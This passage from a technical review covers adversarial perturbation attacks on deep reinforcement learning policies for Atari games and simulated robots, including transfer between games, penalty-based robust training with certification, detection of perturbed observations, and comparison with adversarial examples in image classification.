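### Transfer from related tasks

Inkawhich and colleagues asked whether the adversary needs a policy at all. Their attacker couldn't play the game but could watch the target play and intercept some of its signals. They trained three kinds of substitute network on what such an attacker could see:

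- An imitator predicted the target's next action from the current frames.
- An assessor predicted the return from the current frames and needed to see only the rewards.
- A frame predictor needed only the frames and predicted what the next one would look like.

Inkawhich and colleagues attacked DQN and PPO policies for Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, all trained with random noise. They attacked at every step and averaged the reward over ten episodes.

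The imitators did about as much damage as a substitute policy trained in the game, the benchmark for a strong black-box attack. The assessors usually needed a larger ε to do the same damage. The frame predictors were generally the weakest, except in Breakout, where they did about as well as the imitators. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to Breakout's predictable motion, which leaves mainly the paddle's movement for the network to predict. By learning to predict that movement, the network indirectly learns how the policy plays.

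The result shows that two networks don't need the same outputs or decision boundaries for a perturbation to transfer between them. The imitators also had a different architecture from their targets, so identical architecture is unlikely to explain transfer within a game. A simpler explanation is that all these networks have to track the same things, such as the ball and the paddle, so perturbations that disrupt this tracking would affect any of them.

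More precise attacks transferred less well. FGSM with several steps and momentum did no better than single-step FGSM, and Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the extra steps fit the perturbation too closely to the substitute. An experimenter who lacks the target's weights may therefore get a better estimate of the target's weakness from an attack that takes less computation.

### Directions from another game

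Korkmaz's most surprising result is that a direction from one game can harm a policy trained on another. The table gives the impact of these directions on each target game, and the earlier table covers noise and directions from the same game.

| Target game | Elastic-net | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.496 | 0.022 |
| RoadRunner | 0.816 | 0.919 |
| JamesBond | 0.910 | 0.304 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.993 | 0.036 |
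| TimePilot | 0.312 | 0.017 |
| Pong | 0.946 | 0.966 |

The elastic-net directions did more damage than noise in all six games, though the TimePilot figure has a standard error of 0.118. In JamesBond, a direction from another game did more damage than one from JamesBond. The Carlini–Wagner directions again gave mixed results, working very well in RoadRunner and Pong but doing no more damage than noise in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot.

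Korkmaz also tested pairs of games and found that RoadRunner shared directions especially widely, as the source and as the target. She doesn't say which source game she used for each number in the main results. If she chose the most harmful of five possible sources, those numbers would overstate the effect of a typical source.

### Shared features or similar networks?

Korkmaz interprets these results as evidence that policies learn non-robust features, and that different games share them. A non-robust feature is an input pattern that is useful for the task but that an imperceptible change can alter. She argues that if a perturbation pushes many different choices towards one action, the policy has probably learned to associate the perturbed pattern with that action. The absence of such a push would prove little, because the same feature could favour different actions in different states.

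The argument shows that the policy responds to the pattern, but not that the pattern is useful. A network might respond to it only because of how training happened to set the weights. The pattern in w_b would also push the linear policy described earlier towards one action, whether or not that pattern helped to predict reward.

Similarities between the networks could also explain the transfer between games. Atari policies commonly shrink the screen in the same way and pass it through the same arrangement of convolutional layers, whose filters may come to detect similar edges and spots even when trained on different games. Korkmaz tested the effect of architecture by computing directions with one double DQN and applying them to four variants in Pong. The impact was 1.0 for directions from Pong and at least 0.966 for directions from another game. However, the variants differed only in how training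 selected past experience and in how the final layers combined their outputs, so they probably had similar filters. Pong is also so easy to attack that a moderate difference between the variants would not show.

The screens are also similar. Many Atari games show small objects on a plain background, so a bright spot from one game may look like an object in another. Tekgul and colleagues found indirect evidence that similarity between observations matters. Their averaged-gradient attack worked well in Atari but changed at most 30% of an image classifier's predictions on a large set of varied photographs, compared with a reported 78% for the universal perturbation method they adapted.

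Gaussian noise doesn't rule out these explanations because it matches only the ℓ2 size of the perturbation. At an ℓ2 size of 1, Gaussian noise changes a typical number by 0.006 and hardly any by more than 0.025. A sparse perturbation of the same size could change 25 numbers by 0.2 each, which might be enough to look like an object. Four further tests would help to separate the explanations:

- Shuffle the perturbation's pixels. This keeps its size in every norm but destroys its shape. If it still does as much damage, the shape doesn't matter.
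- Compute the direction on an untrained network with the same architecture. If it harms trained policies, the architecture alone can produce shared directions.
- Reverse the perturbation's sign. In a nearly linear policy, this should favour a different action. If the policy moves towards the same action either way, it is probably falling back on a default response to unfamiliar images.
- Measure how strongly the pattern is present in clean observations, and use a simulator to check whether this predicts which action earns more. A non-robust feature should predict it, while an accident of the weights should not.

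An independent replication of the transfer between games would also need many source observations, several separately trained policies for each game, and results for every pair of games.

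## Testing policies trained to withstand perturbations

The simplest defence against harmful perturbations is to include them in training. This method, called adversarial training, is common for image classifiers. The experimenter perturbs each training image and trains the network to give the correct label. Reinforcement learning, however, has no correct labels, and the policy's actions determine what data it learns from.

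### Why training on perturbed observations can fail

Perturbing observations during training can change the data a policy learns from, whereas a classifier trains on the same images even after it mislabels a perturbed one. A policy that acts on a perturbed observation may take a bad action that leads to states where it earns little reward. For example, a Hopper robot that falls after ten steps provides no data about how to keep hopping.

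The reward may also become the same for every action. If an adversary is strong enough to make a Pong policy lose every point, every action leads to −1, all the advantages are zero, and training no longer favors any action. A weaker adversary avoids this problem but prepares the policy only for weak perturbations.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes an early method by Behzadan and Munir, who periodically added perturbed observations to the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which a DQN learns. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method raised the score in Pong under attack only from −21 to −5.

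Adversarial training failed in two ways when Zhang and colleagues tried it on simulated robots. PPO policies attacked during half of their training steps barely learned the tasks. Without an attack, the Hopper policy earned a reward of 174, compared with 3,168 for an ordinary policy, and the Walker2d policy earned −11, compared with 4,620. A DDPG policy for Hopper learned to move and earned 2,694 without an attack, but its reward fell to 41 under the strongest attack, compared with 606 for an ordinary DDPG policy.

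The PPO result is surprising because the attack used in training, which lowers the estimated value V, hardly affected a fully trained Walker2d policy. A partly trained policy may be more fragile, or the attack may have disrupted learning in some other way.

### Penalising actions that a perturbation can overturn

Zhang and colleagues developed a method that leaves the observations clean while the policy plays. Perturbations enter only when the network updates its weights, through a penalty added to the usual training loss. If a DQN chooses action a at observation s, the penalty is

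max( max over ŝ in B(s) and b ≠ a of [Q(ŝ, b) − Q(ŝ, a)], −c ),

where B(s) is the set of permitted observations and c is a small positive constant.

Suppose action a has a score of 1.0 and action b has 0.7, but the worst permitted perturbation changes these scores to 0.8 and 0.9. The penalty is 0.1, the amount by which b now leads a. Training can reduce it by widening a's lead at the clean observation or by making the scores less sensitive to the observation. Once a leads by at least c at every permitted observation, the penalty stays at −c and no longer affects training.

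The penalty treats the chosen action as correct, so it can make an early mistake harder to unlearn, which is one reason to introduce it late. Zhang and colleagues trained their Atari policies without it for the first 1.5 million of 6 million steps, then gradually raised the perturbation budget from zero to its full size over the next 4 million.

The penalty can also distort the Q-values. Two equally good actions should have equal Q-values, but the penalty pushes those values apart until they differ by c. Korkmaz points to separate evidence that policies trained for robustness learn inaccurate Q-values.

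Robots with continuous actions don't choose from a discrete set, so there is no second-best action that a perturbation could make the policy prefer. The PPO version instead penalises the square of the largest shift in the mean action, measured in standard deviations, that any permitted perturbation can cause.

### Two ways to find the worst perturbation

The penalty depends on the worst permitted perturbation at each observation. PGD searches for this perturbation but may miss it, in which case the penalty is too small. Convex relaxation instead calculates an upper limit on how much any other action's score could exceed that of the action chosen without the perturbation. This limit may be too high but is never too low.

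The simplest form of relaxation passes a range of values through the network. Suppose the network has one input x and two hidden units, u = max(0, x) and v = max(0, x − 0.1), and the score margin is u − v. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6, then u is between 0.4 and 0.6 and v is between 0.3 and 0.5. From these ranges alone, the margin could be as low as 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the software cannot certify the action. But the true margin is 0.1 throughout this range, because u and v depend on the same x.

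A tighter method tracks how each unit depends on the input. Here it would find the correct margin, because both units are linear over the whole range. A unit is harder to handle if its input z can be either positive or negative. If z lies between −1 and 1, for example, the software can use the bounds 0 ≤ max(0, z) ≤ (z + 1)/2.

Zhang and colleagues combined the two methods, and the combination takes a few times as long as an ordinary pass through the network. On one graphics card, training took roughly 15 hours for an ordinary DQN, 40 hours with PGD and 50 hours with convex relaxation.

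### Atari scores at one grey level

The table gives average scores over 50 episodes, without an attack and under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. Fischer and colleagues trained a second network to imitate a DQN's actions, using a defence designed for classifiers. Their scores come from a weaker four-step attack, while the others come from a ten-step attack.

| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist |
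|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21 → −21 | 34 → 0 | 1,308 → 56 |
| Adversarial training | 10 → −21 | 25 → 0 | 1,126 → 9 |
| Imitation | 19.7 → 18.1 | 32.9 → 32.5 | 239 → 191 |
| Penalty with PGD | 21 → 21 | 33.9 → 23.7 | 1,245 → 1,006 |
| Penalty with convex relaxation | 21 → 21 | 30 → 30 | 1,235 → 1,232 |

Adversarial training lowered the clean scores in all three games without making the policies more robust. Policies trained with either version of the penalty kept most of their score under attack. In RoadRunner, the attack reduced the score from 34,032 to 20,402 with the PGD version, but the score stayed at about 44,700 with the convex version.

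The two versions differ much more in what Zhang and colleagues could prove. The software certified all of the convex version's actions in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. It certified none of the PGD version's actions in any game.

In Pong, both versions kept the maximum score of 21. The PGD version did so under the attack that Zhang and colleagues tried, but a different attack might lower its score. For the convex version, no perturbation of up to one grey level could have changed its actions during the tested episodes.

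A certification rate of zero doesn't prove that a policy is weak, because the calculated limits can be far too cautious, as in the example with u and v. Only the convex version's training made those limits smaller. On RoadRunner, the software could not certify more than half of the convex version's actions, yet even a 50-step attack did not reduce its score. The attack may have missed some harmful changes, or the actions it changed may not have affected the score.

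### From certified actions to a certified return

Certifying every action in an episode guarantees the return of only that episode. Other episodes have different random starts, and Zhang and colleagues consider it impractical to check all of them. If every action is certified in a sample of 50 episodes, there is 95% confidence that fewer than about 6% of starts lead to an episode with an uncertified action.

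Even a few uncertified actions leave many combinations to check. At BankHeist's certification rate of 98.4%, an episode with 1,000 decisions would have about 16 uncertified actions, and two possible choices for each would give 65,536 combinations. RoadRunner's rate would give 2⁵²⁵. A changed action can also lead to new states with uncertified actions of their own.

For continuous actions, the software can only bound how far an action moves, which may reveal little about the return. The table gives the reward of PPO policies without an attack and the lowest of their average rewards under five attacks. The first version of the penalty uses noisy gradient steps to search for the worst perturbation, and the second uses convex relaxation.

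| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Penalty with gradient search | Penalty with convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 → 734 | 3,523 → 1,403 | 3,704 → 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 → 914 | 4,912 → 2,468 | 4,487 → 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 → 884 | 6,624 → 6,074 | 6,401 → 4,690 |

For the convex Hopper policy, the certified limit on the KL divergence averaged 0.12, which corresponds to a shift of about half a standard deviation in the mean action. The policy still lost two-thirds of its reward. Humanoid had a much looser limit of 3.5, or about 2.7 standard deviations, but lost only 27%. Hopper balances on one leg, so small torque errors may be enough to make it fall.

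The worst-case rewards may be lower still, because Zhang and colleagues did not include a trained adversary among the five attacks.

### Directions from ordinary policies

Korkmaz has argued in several papers that this kind of training provides less robustness than it appears to. In her 2022 experiments, she computed a direction from one observation of an ordinary double DQN and added it to every observation of a policy trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty. The table shows the impact.

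| Game | Random noise | Direction from the same game | Direction from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| BankHeist | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| RoadRunner | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The directions came from a different policy but still did far more damage than noise. This supports the claim that some directions harm both ordinary and regularised policies at the size tested. Korkmaz goes further and concludes that the two kinds of training produce exactly the same high-sensitivity directions, but the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary policy's smallest-margin direction is also the regularised policy's. The penalty may also have helped in RoadRunner, where a single elastic-net direction had an impact of 0.96 on an ordinary policy.

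An impact of 1.00 in Pong need not conflict with a policy whose every action was certified, because the two results were obtained under different limits on the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by at most one grey level. Korkmaz fixed the perturbation's ℓ2 size at a level where random noise did little harm, but an ℓ2 limit doesn't restrict individual pixels in the same way.

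Zhang and colleagues trained on single frames. If a frame has 84 × 84 pixels, the largest perturbation within their budget of one grey level per pixel has an ℓ2 size of 84/255, or about 0.33. Any perturbation with a larger ℓ2 size must exceed the budget in at least one pixel. A smaller one can also exceed it, since changing a single pixel by 0.3 gives an ℓ2 size of only 0.3 but shifts that pixel by about 76 grey levels.

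A certificate also applies to only one trained network, so Korkmaz's policies would need their own certificates. To compare the two results directly, an experimenter would certify a policy, apply the transferred direction to the same policy and report the perturbation's ℓ∞ size.

Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, also reports that the Carlini–Wagner method changed the actions of policies trained with the penalty in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, using perturbations smaller than 1/255. A valid certificate rules out such a change, so the policies must have been uncertified at the observations where it happened. That is unsurprising if the policies were trained with the PGD version of the penalty, which had no certified actions. If they were trained with the convex version, the change could have happened at the uncertified observations in RoadRunner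 and BankHeist. It would be harder to explain in Freeway, where Zhang and colleagues certified every action of their own convex policy. In this test, Korkmaz looked for changes of action and did not measure the return.

### Where the sensitivity goes

In the same paper, Korkmaz found that the smallest perturbations computed for regularised policies had more of their energy at low frequencies than those for ordinary policies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns vary slowly across the screen, and the lowest frequency is a uniform change in brightness. High-frequency patterns alternate between light and dark from one pixel to the next.

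She also blacked out each pixel in turn and recorded how much lower the resulting action's Q-value was at the clean observation. To measure how widely the effects were spread, she divided the ℓ1 norm of the map of these drops by its ℓ2 norm. If k pixels had equal effects and the rest had none, the ratio would be √k, so its square gives a rough count of the pixels that matter.

| Game | Ordinary policy | Regularised policy |
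|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2,480 | 4 |
| BankHeist | 1,475 | 24 |
| Freeway | 2,887 | 419 |
| RoadRunner | 1,099 | 128 |

Korkmaz interprets these results as evidence that training removes some weaknesses and creates others. The ratio measures how the sensitivity is distributed, not how large the effects are, so a policy that depends on four pixels could be more robust overall than one that depends slightly on thousands. Still, blacking out a bright pixel is far outside the training budget, and an attacker who can change only a few pixels would want to know which ones matter.

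### Natural changes to the image

In her 2023 experiments, Korkmaz applied simple image changes to the observations of policies trained with the penalty and with RADIAL. RADIAL is a later method that calculates a range of possible scores for each action and penalises overlap between the ranges. The table gives the impact in BankHeist.

| Change | Zhang and colleagues' penalty | RADIAL | Ordinary training |
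|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Change of perspective | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Shift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Most of the changes ruined all three policies, but blur hardly affected the policy trained with the penalty. In Pong, too, blur did less damage to the robustly trained policies (impacts of 0.81 and 0.90) than to the ordinary one (1.00). Every other change in Pong had an impact of at least 0.96 on all three.

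These figures show that the training gave little protection against such changes. They don't support Korkmaz's stronger claim that ordinary policies are more robust, because most of the impacts are too close to 1 to rank the policies. Her tests with smaller changes are better evidence for that claim. Raising the brightness setting by between 3.1 and 20 made one robustly trained policy fail almost completely but had a negligible effect on the ordinary policy.

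If that setting is in grey levels, the smallest of these changes is only about three times the training budget. A certificate for one grey level covers a uniform brightening of one level, so the failure begins above one level. The result also fits the finding about low frequencies. However, showing that the penalty causes the weakness would require comparing several separately trained policies of each kind.

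Other attacks produce perturbed images that look more realistic. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses diffusion models, a type of image generator, to guide the perturbation. A certificate for changes of up to one grey level covers the resulting image only if no pixel changes by more than one level.

### Detecting perturbed observations

Another approach is to leave the policy as it is and look for signs that an observation has changed. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, do this by measuring how the policy's loss curves around each observation. The loss is J = −log π(a), where a is the policy's top action. The detector takes a small step η based on the signs of the gradient and calculates

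L = J(s + η) − [J(s) + ∇J(s)·η].

The part in brackets is the loss that a straight line would predict. If the predicted loss is 0.15 and the actual loss is 0.11, then L is −0.04. In the experiments, L was usually clearly negative for clean observations and higher for perturbed ones. The detector records the average and standard deviation of L in clean episodes, then flags any observation whose L is too many standard deviations from that average. This takes one gradient calculation and two passes through the network.

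The difference arises from how an adversary finds a perturbation. Suppose it minimises the loss for its target action plus a penalty on distance. At a local minimum, no small step reduces the total, so the loss cannot curve downwards more sharply than the penalty curves upwards. The loss at a clean observation has no such limit, because training adjusts the weights and not the observation.

When the detector was set to flag 1% of clean observations by mistake, it caught 99.4% to 100% of FGSM perturbations in seven Atari games, 71% to 99% of Carlini–Wagner perturbations, and 69% to 94% of elastic-net ones. Against an adversary that also tried to keep L low, the rate fell to between 38% in Seaquest and 85% in RoadRunner. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen considered only versions of this adversary that kept at least 90% of the original attack's impact.

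A detection rate of 38% may be enough to notice a long attack, since at least one of many perturbed observations would probably raise an alarm. It is much less useful against an adversary that needs only one well-timed perturbation, which would escape detection 62% of the time. The theory also applies only to perturbations optimised for the current observation, not to a fixed direction computed elsewhere or a change in brightness.

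The policy must then respond to the alarm. A false-positive rate of 1% means about ten false alarms in 1,000 clean observations. A poor response can also do more harm than the attack, as happened in the lunar lander benchmark when suspicious observations were replaced with older ones for the DQN.

### Clean return and robustness

Robustness can lower the clean return even with perfect training. Suppose two observations differ by at most two grey levels at every pixel. The image halfway between them is then within one grey level of both. If a policy's actions at both observations are certified against changes of up to one grey level per pixel, each must match its action at the halfway image, so the two actions must be the same. If the best actions at the two observations differ, the policy cannot take the best action at both and be certified at both.

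Atari games probably seldom require this choice, because moving a ball by one pixel changes the image by far more than two grey levels. The convex version's lower clean score in Freeway, 30 instead of 34, therefore more likely comes from the training method than from the game. The larger budgets used for robots can make it hard to tell apart states that need different actions. But the conflict doesn't always arise, since the penalty raised Humanoid's clean reward from 5,271 to more than 6,400. Zhang and colleagues saw the same improvement across at least 15 training runs.

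*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* addresses the related problem of how strong attacks should be during training. It limits their strength so that the policy can still earn reward and learn from it. A single fixed budget cannot easily achieve this, because the same perturbation does far more harm in some states than in others. The approach suits training better than final testing, where an adversary has no reason to limit its attacks.

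### Lower bounds on the return

Certification research is also moving from individual actions to the return. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* distinguishes training methods that improve robustness in tests from methods that guarantee a policy's performance. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning gives extra weight to bad outcomes, for example by measuring the average return over the worst 10% of episodes. This matters if a policy's average return stays high under attack but a few episodes end in disaster.

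In a small task, an experimenter can calculate a lower bound on the return. The experimenter first lists, for each state, every action that the software cannot rule out under a permitted perturbation, then works backwards from the end of the episode, assuming that the adversary always induces the worst action on the list.

In the simplified Pong game, if the software cannot rule out either action when the ball is close, the lower bound is −0.81, the value of missing the ball. If it can certify the good action, the bound is 0.81. When the ball is far away, failing to certify the action leaves the bound unchanged as long as the policy can still reach the ball afterwards. A certification rate counts both failures equally, although only the first affects the return.

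The lists of possible actions may be too long, because they depend on the same cautious limits as the certificates for single actions. The calculation also needs a model of the environment and a manageable number of states. For Pong with perturbations of one grey level, Zhang and colleagues avoided these problems by certifying every action, and their agent scored 21, the maximum. Newer agents fall far short of that result. In the 2026 benchmark of Dreamer agents, even the most robust agent kept less than half of its clean score on the Control Suite under each of the five attacks, averaged over the budgets tested.

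## Comparison with adversarial examples in image classification

Image classifiers and game-playing policies both turn an array of numbers into a set of scores and usually choose the highest, so the same methods can change either choice. A changed label is either right or wrong, but the harm from a changed action can range from none to the loss of the game.

### Attacks, noise and transfer

The similarity is clearest in the attack methods. FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner method all came from image classification and needed little adaptation for policies. Normally trained classifiers and policies can also both fail completely under attack. RobustBench, which ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under attack, includes one normally trained network for comparison. It is tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with attacks that may change each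 pixel value by up to 8/255. The network labels 94.78% of clean images correctly but 0.0% under attack. An attack can likewise reduce a normally trained DQN's Pong score from the highest possible to the lowest.

In both image classification and reinforcement learning, random noise usually does much less damage than an attack. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, tested ordinary policies on four simulated robots. Noise lowered the average return by at most 12%, while the strongest attack reduced it from 3,081 to 79 on Hopper and from 5,381 to −3,107 on Ant. There are exceptions, such as the Walker2d policy in Zhang and colleagues' 2021 experiments, whose reward fell by a third under noise.

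Perturbations transfer between networks in both fields, and for policies they transfer even between training algorithms. Huang and colleagues had reason to doubt that perturbations would transfer between policies at all. A classifier learns from a fixed set of images, but a policy's random starting weights affect which states it visits and therefore what it learns from, so two policies for the same game could end up extracting quite different features from the screen.

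It is less clear whether two policies fooled by the same perturbation make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both mislabelled a perturbed handwritten digit, the two gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues measured only the return after transfer, so we can't tell from their results whether the second policy took the same wrong action as the first.

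### The linear account

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are so nearly linear that many small changes add up, as the second section described. Designers favour nearly linear units because they are easier to train. Earlier explanations had attributed adversarial examples to extreme nonlinearity, perhaps combined with overfitting.

Goodfellow and colleagues offered three kinds of evidence:

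- A single gradient step, which is the best attack only if the network is linear, fooled many kinds of network.
- As they moved one digit further along the FGSM direction, its scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of perturbation sizes.
- The linear classifier agreed with the deep network's mistakes much more often than a radial basis function (RBF) network did. An RBF network responds strongly only near particular patterns, and it chose the same wrong label 54.3% of the time when both were wrong.

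Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that linearity doesn't explain every mistake or every case of transfer.

The success of single-step attacks on policies is good evidence that a linear approximation often works near one observation. The evidence over longer distances is mixed. Kos and Song found that the regions for different actions around one Pong frame were small and fragmented, unlike the broad regions in the digit example. Korkmaz found that the main direction of the loss gradients often changed once an episode was under attack. Both results count against treating a policy as linear throughout an episode, though it could still be approximately linear over a very small step.

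A more direct test would compare, at thousands of observations, the boundary distance that the linear formula predicts with the distance that a thorough search finds. If the two distances agreed closely, linearity would explain most changed actions. The experimenter could also train a linear policy to imitate the deep one and check how often both policies take the same wrong action under the same perturbation.

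### Non-robust features

The linear account explains how many small changes can add up, but not why a network gives weight to such faint patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the patterns are non-robust features that help predict the correct label. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them.

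Their main experiment had three steps:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick another class at random, such as cat. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network labels it a cat.
2. Put the image in a new training set with the label "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
3. Train a new network only on images made in this way, then test it on ordinary, unperturbed images with their correct labels.

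The new network did far better than chance. Since the new classes were random, it could not have learned the right answers from the visible content of the training images. It must have learned them from the perturbations, which therefore contained patterns that also predict the class of ordinary images.

Korkmaz's evidence for non-robust features in policies is less direct. Similar networks and similar screens could also produce her results (see the section on shared directions), and she did not test whether the patterns are useful for playing the game.

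An experimenter could adapt the test by Ilyas and colleagues to policies. They would perturb recorded game frames until a trained policy chose a randomly selected action, label each frame with that action, and train a new network to predict the labels. The new network would then play with clean observations. If it scored well above random play, the perturbations would contain patterns that help a policy choose good actions. If it did no better than random play, the result would be harder to interpret, because small imitation errors can lead the network to states that the recorded frames don't cover.

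The linear and non-robust-feature accounts are compatible. A linear classifier that gives weight to thousands of faint but useful patterns would fit both.

### From changed outputs to lost performance

A policy has no correct label, so most gradient attacks use its top action instead. This makes little difference to calculating the perturbation. Huang and colleagues note that attackers of image classifiers had already used the network's prediction when they lacked the true label.

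An experimenter can measure the damage to a classifier by checking its answers against the labels, but the only general test of a policy's actions is the return. Benchmarks such as RobustBench count an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly both with and without the perturbation, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. A policy's return, however, can rise under attack. In tests by Li and colleagues, one attack raised the average return of a robustly trained Hopper policy from 2,101 to 3,156.

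Changing an agent's action also sometimes has no effect. Pong has six actions but only three distinct effects. If two actions produce each effect, switching to a different action at random makes no difference one time in five. In image classification, any change from the correct label counts as an error when accuracy is measured.

If an adversary changes a classifier's labels for 10% of the images, and those labels were all correct, the classifier's accuracy falls by exactly 10 percentage points.

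Suppose a policy normally wins every rally in a Pong game of 21 rallies, each lasting 60 steps. An adversary changes six of the policy's actions in each rally, which is also 10%. If it changes them while the ball is moving away, the paddle has time to recover and the score stays at 21. If it uses them to hold the paddle still as the ball approaches, the policy loses every rally and its score falls to −21.

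| Network | Outputs changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 10% | Accuracy falls by 10 points |
| Pong policy, ball moving away | 10% | Score stays at 21 |
| Pong policy, ball approaching | 10% | Score falls from 21 to −21 |

The timing of a perturbation matters for policies in a way it doesn't in a standard classifier test. An adversary that perturbs a quarter of the test images can lower accuracy by at most 25 percentage points, whichever images it chooses. By contrast, Lin and colleagues' attack on a quarter of the steps reduced the reward about as much as an attack on every step.

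Attacks on policies are also harder to combine than attacks on image classifiers. *RobustBench* describes its main test, AutoAttack, as an ensemble of attacks, some of which use the network's weights. The experimenter can try each attack on an image and count the image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. This works because each image is a separate test. In an episode, an attack at one step changes the later observations, so the experimenter can't join the most harmful steps from several recorded episodes and has to run the combined attack in the game.

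### Training on perturbed inputs

Training on perturbed inputs has worked much more reliably for classifiers than for reinforcement learning policies. Goodfellow and colleagues gave perturbed images half the weight in a digit classifier's training loss, and its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The PPO policies that Zhang and colleagues attacked during training barely learned their tasks.

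These experiments used different attacks and networks, so they don't isolate the cause of the contrast. As the previous section described, a policy's mistakes during training change the data it learns from, while a classifier's don't, and this probably explains part of the contrast.

### Why the usual budgets don't rank the networks

Many Atari tests allow each pixel value to change by up to 1/255, compared with 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The ImageNet budget is still in use: *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a 2026 paper, draws its robust classifiers from models trained or ranked at 4/255. The difference in budgets doesn't show that policies are eight times as fragile as CIFAR-10 classifiers.

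One reason is that the inputs have different lengths. The table gives the size of a perturbation that changes every number in the input by the full budget.

| Input | Numbers | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Atari frame | 7,056 | 1/255 | 0.33 | 28 |
| Four stacked Atari frames | 28,224 | 1/255 | 0.66 | 111 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 96 |
| ImageNet image | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 | 2,361 |

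Under the linear approximation, the largest change in a score margin is the perturbation's ℓ1 size multiplied by the average absolute gradient. If two networks had the same average absolute gradient, the Atari budget for four frames would allow a slightly larger change in the margin than the CIFAR-10 budget. Real networks have different gradients and margins, so the table doesn't rank them.

Another reason is that both budgets are large enough to make some ordinary networks fail completely. Once a classifier scores 0% or a Pong policy scores −21, a larger perturbation can't lower the score further, so neither score shows how small a perturbation would have been enough. In Pong, Sun and colleagues' adversary needed only about a twentieth of a grey level.

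A perturbation budget must also be small enough to leave the correct label unchanged, or even a perfect network would fail. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% as networks and training grow. They estimate that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some perturbed images no longer match their original labels. Their human test was small, so the exact human figure is uncertain. For a policy, the perturbed observation must still contain enough information to choose a good action, and whether it does can vary between states.

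### Current robust accuracy of classifiers

The highest robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list is 73.71%, from a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million synthetic images. Its clean accuracy is 93.68%. A well-known network from 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. In April 2026, the list had no entry dated later than 2024, so newer networks that aren't listed may have higher robust accuracy.

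*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a robust accuracy of 62.12% and a clean accuracy of 78.80% for the top model on ImageNet. This ranking uses AutoAttack alone, and other attacks can find more errors. On the CIFAR-10 list, one network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack that took account of its defence, a drop large enough to move it from first place to second.

The BankHeist policy that Zhang and colleagues trained with convex relaxation appears much more robust than the best CIFAR-10 network. It kept almost its whole score under attack, while the network loses about a fifth of its correct answers. But the attack on the policy changed pixels by at most one grey level instead of eight, and the policy's score would not reflect any changed action that had no effect on the game. The classifier must also handle varied photographs, whereas the frames of one Atari game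 are much alike.

A fair comparison would give both kinds of network the same inputs, outputs and architecture:

1. Train a policy, then record the frames it sees and the actions it chooses.
2. Train a classifier with the same architecture to predict those actions from the frames.
3. Run the same attacks on both networks, using frames that the classifier did not see in training, and compare their boundary distances.
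4. Let both networks play the game under attack and compare their returns.

The third step would test whether reinforcement learning itself produces more fragile networks. The fourth would measure how much of the damage comes from action changes that matter in the game. Both would need several training runs of each kind.

### The cost of robustness

Robust training often lowers clean performance in both fields. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet classifiers with ordinary networks of the same architecture. The robust classifiers' clean accuracy was 8.5 percentage points lower on average, ranging from 20.5 points lower to 0.4 points higher. Li and colleagues found that training simulated robots against the strongest adversary reduced clean return by amounts ranging from 32% on Hopper to 72% on HalfCheetah. The two sets of figures are not comparable because accuracy and return have different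 scales.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, robust classifiers lose accuracy on clean images partly because they can't rely on features that a small perturbation can reverse, even when those features predict the label well. Limited data and network size may add to the loss. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy only 1.1 points below that of the ordinary network on the list, but the robust network is larger and was trained on far more images. An ordinary network of the same size, trained on as many images, might be more accurate than both. On handwritten digits, adversarial training even reduced Goodfellow and colleagues' clean error rate, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

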